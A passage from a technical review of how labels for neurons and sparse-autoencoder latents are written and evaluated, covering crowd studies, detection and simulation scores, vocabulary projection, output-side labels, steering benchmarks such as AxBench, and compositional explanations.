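MILAN's labels were therefore closer to the annotators' labels than those were to one another, but this does not make MILAN's labels better. MILAN learned to predict what people write, and its labels were plainer, averaging 2.7 words to the annotators' 4.5 and using about 1,000 distinct words to their 4,600. A plain phrase can be fairly close to three human labels that are far from each other. The two agreement figures also may not be strictly comparable, because a program's label is compared with three human labels and a person's with only two.

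Some of MILAN's mistakes were obvious. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to a unit that a person had described as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", and "similar color patterns" to a BigGAN unit that a person had labelled "sea life". It labelled another unit "athletes", although the highlighted regions showed the crowd.

Hernandez and colleagues regard agreement with people as only a sanity check, and argue that labels should be judged by what people can do with them. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with a random class name in the corner. Of the 1,024 neurons they examined, 300 had labels that mentioned text, words or letters. They switched these off one by one, starting with those that mattered least for ordinary images. Switching off 13 raised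 accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while applying the same procedure to all neurons, regardless of label, raised it by less than one point. The labels therefore identified neurons that were causing errors. However, they used the misleading test images to decide how many neurons to switch off. When they made that decision without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

The evidence is mixed on whether people write better labels than programs do for features in language models. In 2023, contractors hired by OpenAI wrote better labels than GPT-4. A year later, EleutherAI reported that labels from language models were similar to those from people, and an explainer trained by Choi and colleagues scored slightly higher than a human expert.

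### Whether people and automatic scores prefer the same labels

When one model writes a label and another uses it to predict activations, the label could in principle score well by working as a code that only models can read. OpenAI checked for this by asking people to compare labels, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred those with higher simulation scores. This makes a hidden code unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the preferred labels were right, because most labels in the project were bad and people can prefer the better of two bad labels. OpenAI also found that larger models were better at predicting activations from labels, though none had yet reached human performance.

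Automated measures agree more closely with people on a different question, whether a unit is easy to understand. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) starts from an experiment in which people see the images that activate a unit most and those that activate it least, and decide which of two new images belongs with the first group. The paper replaces the person with a program that measures how similar images look. A unit's score is the average probability that the program chooses correctly, and this score correlates highly with people's results. However, the task involves no labels, so it can show that a unit responds to something recognisable but not that a label describes it correctly.

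Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, see an advantage in evaluating latents without labels. The usual scores depend on the latent, the model that writes the label and the model that applies it, so it is hard to tell which of the three caused a low score.

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne report the sharpest disagreement between people and automatic scores. They asked interpretability researchers to label SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers could read activating examples, test their own prompts and force latents on. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared these labels with those from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring labels, and from their own agent. The table gives average scores for 27 latents.

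| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' labels scored little better than chance on detection and fuzzing, in which a judge model has to apply the label. They were almost level on the embedding score, which needs no judge. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better despite these scores, because careful labellers look at weak activations, which make up over 98% of the total and are much less tidy than the strongest ones, and add qualifications to cover them. The judge then has trouble applying the longer label.

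For example, Delphi's label for one latent, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A competent judge should accept a text containing "so far" under either label, and few texts without "so far" will contain "thus far" or "to date". The low score is therefore probably because the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to apply a fairly simple label. But Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect that many latents have no accurate one-sentence description, in which case a better judge would only partly help.

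They also read Delphi's labels for 50 latents and rejected 19 of them. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the inputs of latents that were better explained by their effect on the output. Three were unclear or far too long, including one of 89 words for a pattern that the reviewers described in 14. Two were wrong, including one that mentioned "short substrings" when the latent fired on tokens ending in "u". The study is small and the reviewers set the criteria themselves, but their examples show that a label can pass a judge model's check and still be of little use to a reader.

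Knowing how the score works may matter more than skill at labelling. The expert who nearly matched Choi and colleagues' explainer could see the simulator's scores, and so could Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. On one latent, the agent rephrased the label 45 times in a row without running any further tests, for a gain of about 2%.

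### Why top-activating images measure only recall

In the usual crowd study, people rate how well a label matches a unit's top-activating images. They never see images that fit the label but do not activate the unit, so the study cannot detect low precision.

Suppose that a unit responds only to fire engines, and that a dataset of 50,000 images contains 2,000 vehicles, 50 of which are fire engines. People who see the unit's top 15 images will agree that "vehicle" fits all of them. The label has perfect recall, but its precision is only 50/2,000, or 2.5%. If the unit is simply on or off, the correlation between its activation and the presence of a vehicle is about 0.15. The correlation for "fire engine" would be 1, yet the crowd study might give both labels a perfect score.

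The study measures recall only over the strongest activations, so it would not show whether the unit also fired weakly on red buses.

### Asking people to mark the concept instead

Oikarinen and colleagues designed a crowd study that avoids this problem by giving people a simpler job. Workers see 15 images and a label, such as "ground beetle", and select the images that match it, without having to judge the unit. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the unit's activations and the presence of the labelled concept over the whole dataset. They chose correlation because it had passed their tests with labels that were too narrow or too broad.

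Human marking is expensive. One worker's answer for one image costs 0.4 cents, so having three workers mark all 50,000 images for a single label costs $600. A small random sample is cheaper but usually useless. In the fire-engine example, there is a 91% chance that 90 random images include no fire engine, and the correlation can't be estimated without one.

The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Let ā(x) be the unit's activation on image x, and c̄(x) the presence of the concept, each with its average subtracted and divided by its standard deviation. The correlation is the average of ā(x) · c̄(x) over all images. Images where this product is large, whether positive or negative, contribute most to the average, so the ideal sampling probability is

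q(x) ∝ |ā(x) · c̄(x)|

Nobody knows c̄(x) before the study, so the researchers used an estimate from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. Workers then marked the sampled images, and the estimated correlation over a sample of n images is

ρ = (1/n) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] · ā(x) · c̄(x)

where p(x) is the probability under random sampling, here 1/50,000. If an image was ten times as likely to be in the sample as under random sampling, it counts a tenth as much. If SigLIP guesses badly, the sample is less efficient, but the correction still removes the resulting bias.

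A mistaken SigLIP estimate could also give an important image a very low sampling probability and therefore a very large weight. *Beyond Top Activations*, the version of the study published in 2026, limits the weight by assigning a fifth of the total probability to random sampling. Since q(x) is then at least p(x)/5, no image can have more than five times the weight it would have under random sampling.

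### Allowing for careless answers

The workers also made mistakes. The researchers tested them on five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, and known correct answers, and 13% of the workers' answers were wrong. This error rate does much more damage when the concept is rare. If one worker marked all 50,000 images for "fire engine" with this error rate, they would mark about 44 of the 50 fire engines and some 6,500 other images. Even if a unit fired on exactly the fire engines, its correlation with the worker's marks would be about 0.07 instead of 1.

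Majority voting helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. If k out of m workers select an image, η is the error rate and β is the probability before anyone has looked, then

P(present) = β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − β)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

With η at 13% and β at 1%, an image that two workers both select has a 31% chance of showing the concept, though a majority vote would treat it as certain. If only one of the two selects it, their answers cancel out and the probability stays at 1%.

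The researchers also tried replacing the fixed β with SigLIP's own estimate for each image. If SigLIP gives a probability of 60% and both workers select the image, the combined estimate is over 98%. This reduced the error further, but the estimate is no longer based purely on human judgement.

In the first version of the study, importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30, and Bayes' rule cut the number of answers by a further factor of about 5. The researchers scored 1,000 labels, from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Scoring them with 90 images per label and two workers per image cost $720. The researchers estimated that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 with random images and ordinary voting.

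The results in the published version are less optimistic. In a larger test, with ten neurons and 600 images for each, the workers' error rate was 23%. At that rate, if an image starts with a 5% chance of showing the concept and two of three workers select it, the chance rises to only 15%. The researchers therefore repeated the main study with 180 images per label and three workers per image, which cost $2,160. They now estimate that sampling cuts the cost about 13-fold and Bayes' rule a further 3-fold, which together make it about 40 times lower than the roughly $90,000 the ordinary approach would cost. In their test, the estimated correlation for a single label was typically off by about a fifth of its value with SigLIP and a quarter without it. Averages over many neurons are more reliable.

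### Simple methods did better than language models

The table shows the published version's results, averaged over the two classifiers. The automatic score uses SigLIP instead of people to decide which images show the concept. "People only" uses the same starting probability for every image, and the last column uses SigLIP's estimates.

| Method | How it finds a label | Automatic score | People only | People and SigLIP |
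|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts from a list to the whole range of activations | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Picks the word whose CLIP scores best match the activations | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | Picks the dataset category that best separates high activations from low | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | Lets an agent run experiments | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model describe top-activating images | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

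Linear Explanations can combine several concepts, but here each method could use only one. In the first version, the averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, and Linear Explanations also ranked first, with CLIP-Dissect second.

The two methods that write free text with large language models did no better than methods that choose from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because methods that focus on the strongest activations tend to produce labels that are too specific for the weaker ones, and because the language models were inconsistent. MAIA sometimes wrote the best label, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but at other times answered only "Undetermined Selectivity".

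The result may not hold for current explainers, because MAIA ran on GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both from 2024. It also covers only late layers of two image classifiers. The researchers expect language models to do better on SAE latents, whose top-activating examples are more representative.

The neurons are also part of the problem. None of the tested ResNet-50 neurons had a label with a very high correlation, and one fired on both trains and invertebrates. In the vision transformer, several neurons had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seemed to fire only on mountain goats and ibex.

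The automatic scores agree with human judgement, but less closely than with the last column, which ranks the five methods in the same order. SigLIP contributed to both the automatic scores and that column, and Linear Explanations had also used SigLIP to choose its labels. In the column for people only, the top two methods stay in place, but the other three change order, with differences too small to mean much. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is also no longer statistically significant there for either classifier.

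The researchers also ran a test that did not use SigLIP as a judge. They used the labels to search ResNet-50 for neurons that could recognise the categories of other image collections. For each category, they took the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the category's name and measured how well its activation separated images of that category from the rest. They tested four of the methods, leaving out MAIA. The methods' average scores over three collections put them in the same order as in the crowd study, though the differences were small.

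Human judgements are not always worth paying for in such studies. On the ten neurons with known answers, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per label. Combining human answers with SigLIP worked best for budgets between 100 and 1,000 answers, and human answers alone worked best above that. The results might differ for abstract or specialised concepts, because these neurons responded to ordinary categories of objects, which SigLIP recognises well.

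### What agreement between people can establish

Raters can disagree for several reasons. In the published crowd study, the researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.27 for the labels of ResNet-50 neurons and 0.19 for those of the vision transformer. Some labels were too vague for anyone to apply. But in the test with known answers, three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a sample of the images, while the crowd workers reached only 0.40. Careful raters can agree on a clear concept, so much of the noise came from haste or lack of knowledge.

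High agreement can also be interpreted in different ways. When people rate a label next to the images or texts that activate a unit most, they judge whether it plausibly summarises what they see. They can all judge this correctly even when the label is wrong for the unit, as "vehicle" is for the unit that fires on fire engines. People also find patterns easily, even along random directions, as in the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Marking images avoids this last problem because the workers look for a named concept rather than for a pattern.

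The crowd study is still biased towards simple concepts. Workers took about 15 seconds for each page of 15 images, which left hardly any time to look up what a ground beetle was, as the instructions told them to do if they did not know. If workers mark many other insects as ground beetles, or miss the real ones, a correct label gets a lower score, which is not a risk for a label like "red objects". Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that crowd studies may favour simple labels for this reason, and suggest recruiting experts for specialised subjects. The problem is probably worse for language models, since a unit may respond to a programming construct or a point of grammar that most people could not identify.

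Feldhus and Kopf note that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related areas of language research. They suggest that this is partly because deciding what a polysemantic unit does is hard and expensive, and partly because researchers have mostly written explanations for experts who debug models.

In these studies, rating and marking did not test what a unit does to the model's output, because people saw only the unit's inputs. People can also judge outputs. Feldhus and Kopf mention a study whose participants assessed whether a unit's effect on the output matched its label. The experts recruited by Parkhamchuk and Payne could force latents on and read the resulting text. One of them concluded that a latent anticipates a next token related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the latent's inputs scored 85.5%. Detection measures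 only how well a label predicts which texts activate the latent, so correctly describing what the latent makes the model write does not raise a label's score.

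## What switches a unit on and what the unit then does

A unit's input vector determines when it fires, and its output vector determines what it adds to the residual stream. The two vectors can relate to different concepts.

The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires most strongly on words for events, such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". It promotes the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", and seems to help the model complete phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day". The label "events" accurately describes what activates this latent, but someone who forced it on to get text about elections would probably get text about weeks and months.

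### Reading the output vector

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies the final residual stream vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Each unit adds its output vector v to the same residual stream, so researchers can multiply v by this matrix too:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

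Here W is the vocabulary matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The highest entries in w belong to the tokens that the unit promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. This method, called vocabulary projection or the logit lens, doesn't require running the model on any text.

In an invented version of the events latent, the residual stream has only two coordinates. The first is high when the current word names an event, and the second is high when the next word is likely to be a unit of time. The latent's input vector is (1, 0) and its output vector is (−0.2, 1). At the word "election" the residual stream is (3, 0), so the activation is 3. Without the rescaling, the projection is as follows.

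| Token | Its row in the matrix | Product with the output vector | Change in logit at activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| election | (1, 0) | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| funeral | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| year | (0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 2.94 |
| day | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| pizza | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The unit multiplies the odds of "year" over "pizza" by e^2.94, or about 19, and makes the event words slightly less likely. An explainer given the top-activating examples would label the unit "events", while one given the projection would label it "units of time".

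*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* measured how often the text that activates a neuron matches the token it promotes, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, the researchers took the passage that activated it most and checked whether the next word was the neuron's most promoted token. This almost never happened in the first ten layers. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from guessing, though the great majority of neurons still did not match. The test is strict, since it uses one passage and one token per neuron. Among the 100 neurons whose projections favoured a single token most heavily, 46 promoted a token that came next in at least one of their top 50 passages. One of these neurons promotes "each", and 68% of its top passages continued with that word, including "But when bees and wasps resemble". Another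 promotes "jail", which followed only 4% of its top passages.

The lack of matches in early layers may be partly due to the projection. The vocabulary matrix is designed for the end of the network, and early layers may represent information differently. An early unit can also act mainly by changing what later units do, and the projection leaves out this indirect effect.

Even a correct output-side label describes only one of many contributions to a layer's output. In the same model, a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron. The projections can still help to change a model. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that single output vectors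 often promote concepts that people recognise, and they used this to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 by almost half.

### Testing a label on both sides

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels based on three kinds of evidence. The first was the usual top-activating examples, and the second was the 50 most promoted and 50 most suppressed tokens from vocabulary projection. The third, TokenChange, was the set of tokens whose logits changed most on average when the researchers forced the unit to a high value while the model read 32 random passages. Unlike vocabulary projection, TokenChange includes effects that pass through later layers. GPT-4o mini turned each kind of evidence into a label.

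Each label was then tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is lenient, and a label that is much too broad can pass it. But if the unit fires on none of the ten sentences, both averages are zero and the label fails, so pass rates can be well below 50%.

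For the output test, the subject model continued short openings such as "I think" with the unit forced to several values, and did the same with two other units chosen at random. A judge model read the label and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that came from the labelled unit. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test.

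| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream latents | Gemma 2 2B, MLP latents | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream latents | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
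| All three, given to the explainer together | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three finished labels, joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Of the labels made from a single source, those from top-activating examples did best of the three on inputs but usually worst on outputs. The exception is the Llama latents, where they did about as well on outputs as those from TokenChange and better than those from projection.

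The neuron results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to use labels to edit a model. Labels from top-activating examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, but passed the output test only slightly more often than guessing would. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested labels that Choi and colleagues had selected from many candidates by simulation score. These passed 89.8% of the time on inputs, the best of any method, and 39.0% on outputs. Selecting labels that better predicted activations therefore did very little to improve them as descriptions of what the neurons do. The output-side methods did better on the output test, but still passed less than half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which would make their units harder to steer.

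For the Gemma residual stream latents, the explainer given all the evidence produced labels that scored 10 points higher on inputs and 8 points higher on outputs than those from the best single source. Joining the three finished labels worked slightly better for outputs but worse for inputs. If only one label can be stored per unit, it therefore makes sense to base it on evidence about both inputs and outputs.

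The researchers also read and compared two labels for each of 100 Gemma latents, one from top-activating examples (input-side) and one from projection (output-side). They considered labels that had passed both tests, so a mismatch did not necessarily mean that one label was bad. The two labels were similar for 41% of latents. For 23%, the output-side label was a more general version of the other, such as birdwatching instead of information about bird species. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as events and units of time. Another latent in this group fires on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. One of these latents had the input-side label "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events" and an output-side label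 about self-reflection and purpose.

Output-side labels can also help find inputs that activate "dead" latents, which don't fire on anything in the dataset that researchers use to label them. SAEs often contain such latents, and in some Gemma SAEs they make up as much as 29% of the total. The explainer has no top-activating examples to work from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead latents and used their projections and TokenChange results to create about 1,600 prompts for each. Of the sampled latents, 62% of those in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers fired on at least one prompt. Most of the successful prompts were only a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. The latents can therefore fire, but this is weak evidence that they do anything when the model reads ordinary text.

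The output-side methods also need little computation. For all the MLP units in Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that finding top-activating examples takes about 140 times as much computation as projection and 390 times as much as TokenChange, even with a small sample of 25,000 passages. But projection and TokenChange can only describe effects that show up as particular tokens, so they may fail for a unit that tracks position in a text, for example. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the output test was noisy and that the labels were sensitive to the wording of the explainer's prompt.

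Later results suggest that more capable explainers mainly improve descriptions of what switches a unit on. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same two tests on latents from two layers in each of three models. Labels written by GPT-5 scored an average of 13 percentage points higher on the input test than Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, but only 3 points higher on the output test. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern.

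He and colleagues also trained their own explainer, which receives the latent's output direction instead of examples. The researchers insert this direction into the explainer's residual stream at the position of a placeholder word. They trained the explainer to prefer labels that another model could use to write text that strongly activates the latent. The explainer's labels scored 16 points higher than Neuronpedia's default labels on inputs and 8 points higher on outputs. The training rewarded only success on inputs, so the gain on outputs may come from giving the explainer the output direction.

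### Scoring the effect of an intervention

Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts share no simple property, and the label based on its inputs had a detection score of only 0.6. The latent's effect on the output is easy to see, but to describe its inputs, an explainer would have to work out how the model predicts that a word about reputation is coming.

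Their intervention score measures whether steered text makes the label more probable. A judge model M assigns a probability to the label z after reading a text that the subject model wrote with the latent forced on, and after reading one that it wrote normally. The score is the average difference between the logarithms:

S = E[log p_M(z | steered text) − log p_M(z | normal text)]

If the label's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, for example, the difference is ln 10, or about 2.3. A strong enough intervention could give almost any latent a high score by making the model repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at the same strength, defined as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence.

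Latents from a trained SAE had higher intervention scores than those from a randomly initialised one, and their own labels scored higher than labels assigned at random. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure whether an input-side label picks out the right tokens. The two scores apply to different labels for the same latent, one written from its effects and one from its inputs. A latent with a low fuzzing score may therefore still be useful for steering, and discarding all such latents may remove some of the best ones.

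Neuronpedia has changed its labelling to catch units like the reputation latent, which it calls "say X" features because they are best described by the token they predict. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, explains that the older method focused on the tokens where a unit fires, and so tended to miss what comes next. The new method also gives the explainer the unit's most promoted tokens and the tokens that immediately follow its strongest activations. If the tokens that follow have a pattern, the explainer writes a label that starts with "say".

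For one unit, the old method produced the label "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. In the new list, every following token was "8", so the label became "say 8". The promoted tokens didn't help because they were unrelated to the number. For another unit, the old label mixed locations, political words and code, but the promoted tokens were all cities, so the new label was "cities".

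The label "say 8" is plausible, but it does not establish that the unit makes the model say 8. The list of following tokens comes from existing text, so it shows only that the unit fires before an 8. Since the unit doesn't promote 8 directly, any such effect would have to pass through later layers, and testing for it would require an intervention. Lin also warns that the method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, because it often relies on lists of tokens rather than whole passages.

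Other methods let the explainer see the results of interventions. The agent in *automating interpretability with agents 2* can look up the tokens a latent promotes and use the latent to steer the model while working on a label. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes steering as an alternative to top-activating images for labelling units in vision models.

### Choosing a latent to steer with

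The clearest test of whether labels help people control a model is to pick a latent by its label, force it on, and read the result. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did this for 500 Neuronpedia labels in each of four layers, two from Gemma 2 2B and two from Gemma 2 9B. The model had to follow ordinary instructions while the latent was on. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

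score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response with 1, 2 and 2 points gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by filling the response with the concept and ignoring the instruction.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detected the concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over the four layers.

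| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
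| Linear probe, a direction trained to detect the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Latents chosen by label steered badly. The low detection score suggests that many of the labels were wrong about the inputs. Wu and colleagues then ignored the latents' labels and chose whichever latent best detected the concept in a set of labelled examples. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The linear probe was among the worst methods for steering even though it was among the best for detection. Confirming that a unit detects a concept is therefore not enough to justify using it for steering. This agrees with the swap experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which choosing neurons by label was usually no better than choosing at random.

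Wu and colleagues partly blame the labelling. Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and they expected that better labels might raise the scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the choice of latents instead. They take the 20 tokens that a latent promotes most according to vocabulary projection, and calculate two scores:

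- The *input score* is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. It is high when the latent fires on the same words that it promotes.
- The *output score* measures whether forcing the latent on really makes these words likely. The researchers amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience,", and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate (1 − r/V) · p and subtract the same quantity without the intervention.

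A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. At moderate strength it had no visible effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a". At high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent seems to pass on to later layers which word the model has just read, rather than make the model write "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. It promotes "hair", and at a suitable strength the model wrote about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

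Few of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Latents that scored high on both often promoted words that go with the ones they fire on. For example, one latent fires on "contact", and forcing it on made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

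Removing latents with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of the total, made steering noticeably more effective, whereas removing the same number at random made no difference. Filtering also helped among late latents alone, so the improvement did not come only from favouring later layers. Arad and colleagues then applied the filter to AxBench in Gemma 2 9B.

| Latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
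|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, for comparison | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report for their filtered results is relative to the figures from Wu and colleagues. Their own unfiltered results were higher than those figures, possibly because they used different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. Compared with these unfiltered results, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose latents failed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and prompting include every concept. The filter is still worth using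 because it takes only one run of the model per latent. But it selects among labelled latents without correcting their labels, so a user whose concept belongs to a rejected latent has to find another latent.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives some evidence that inputs can be a better guide to steering than earlier work suggested. The study labelled latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It measured how well a latent's activity in a post predicted each tag, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common the tag is. After removing latents with very low output scores, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each site. On several sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

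Leaving out the output-score filter made only a modest difference. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Jørgensen and Hansen found this surprising because their main selection criterion was a match with inputs.

The conflict with AxBench may come from how the two studies chose their concepts. Wu and colleagues started with a fixed concept and took the best available latent, even if it was poor. Jørgensen and Hansen searched many tags and latents and kept only the closest matches, so their result applies to concepts that the SAE represents unusually well. Their labels were also simpler, which improved the scores for prompting too. A close match with human-tagged text is some reason to try a latent, but a concept chosen in advance may have no usable latent.

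Comparisons of whole SAEs also show a weak link between interpretable inputs and useful effects. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked SAEs by how interpretable their latents were and by how well they steered, and found a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The link was strongest for SAEs with few latents active at once, and sometimes reversed for those with many.

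Part of the difficulty may be that users look for one best latent when an SAE has split a concept among several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the common practice of picking the latents whose activations are most strongly associated with a behaviour did not give the best steering. Latents whose directions were close to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding these neighbours to the selection.

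## Units with several concepts and concepts with several units

A label can fail even when the explainer works correctly, because a unit may respond to several concepts and several units may share one concept. Researchers have written labels that combine concepts to describe units that respond to more than one. They have also replaced neurons with SAE latents, hoping that each latent's label would need only one concept.

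### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas. The method still chooses the label with the highest IoU, but the label can now be a formula such as "cat OR dog", which covers pixels that show either animal, or "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which covers water that isn't blue. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search. It keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a chosen length.

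For 512 units in a scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas that combine up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula for the same unit scored 0.17. It included tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit seems to respond to most kinds of sports ground. Formulas can also express conditions that no single word covers. In a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, one neuron fires mainly when "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second.

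Part of the rise in IoU is automatic. Suppose a formula shares I pixels with the unit's mask, and U pixels belong to at least one of the two. Adding a concept with OR brings in i new pixels inside the mask and o outside it, so the IoU becomes (I + i)/(U + o), which is higher than before whenever i/o is greater than I/U. At an IoU of 0.05, a new concept raises the score if it adds more than one matching pixel for every 20 that don't match. A ten-concept formula may thus include several concepts that lie mostly outside the unit's mask.

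The search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the best one, within the usual restrictions on how concepts combine. When the concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the labels from beam search were not the best available.

Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 units and judged that 31% of them responded to at least some unrelated concepts. For another 28 units, the words in the formula seemed unrelated but the images had something in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that responds to vertical rails, which the list of concepts did not include. A reader who saw only the formula would probably have called this unit polysemantic.

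### Separate labels for weak and strong activations

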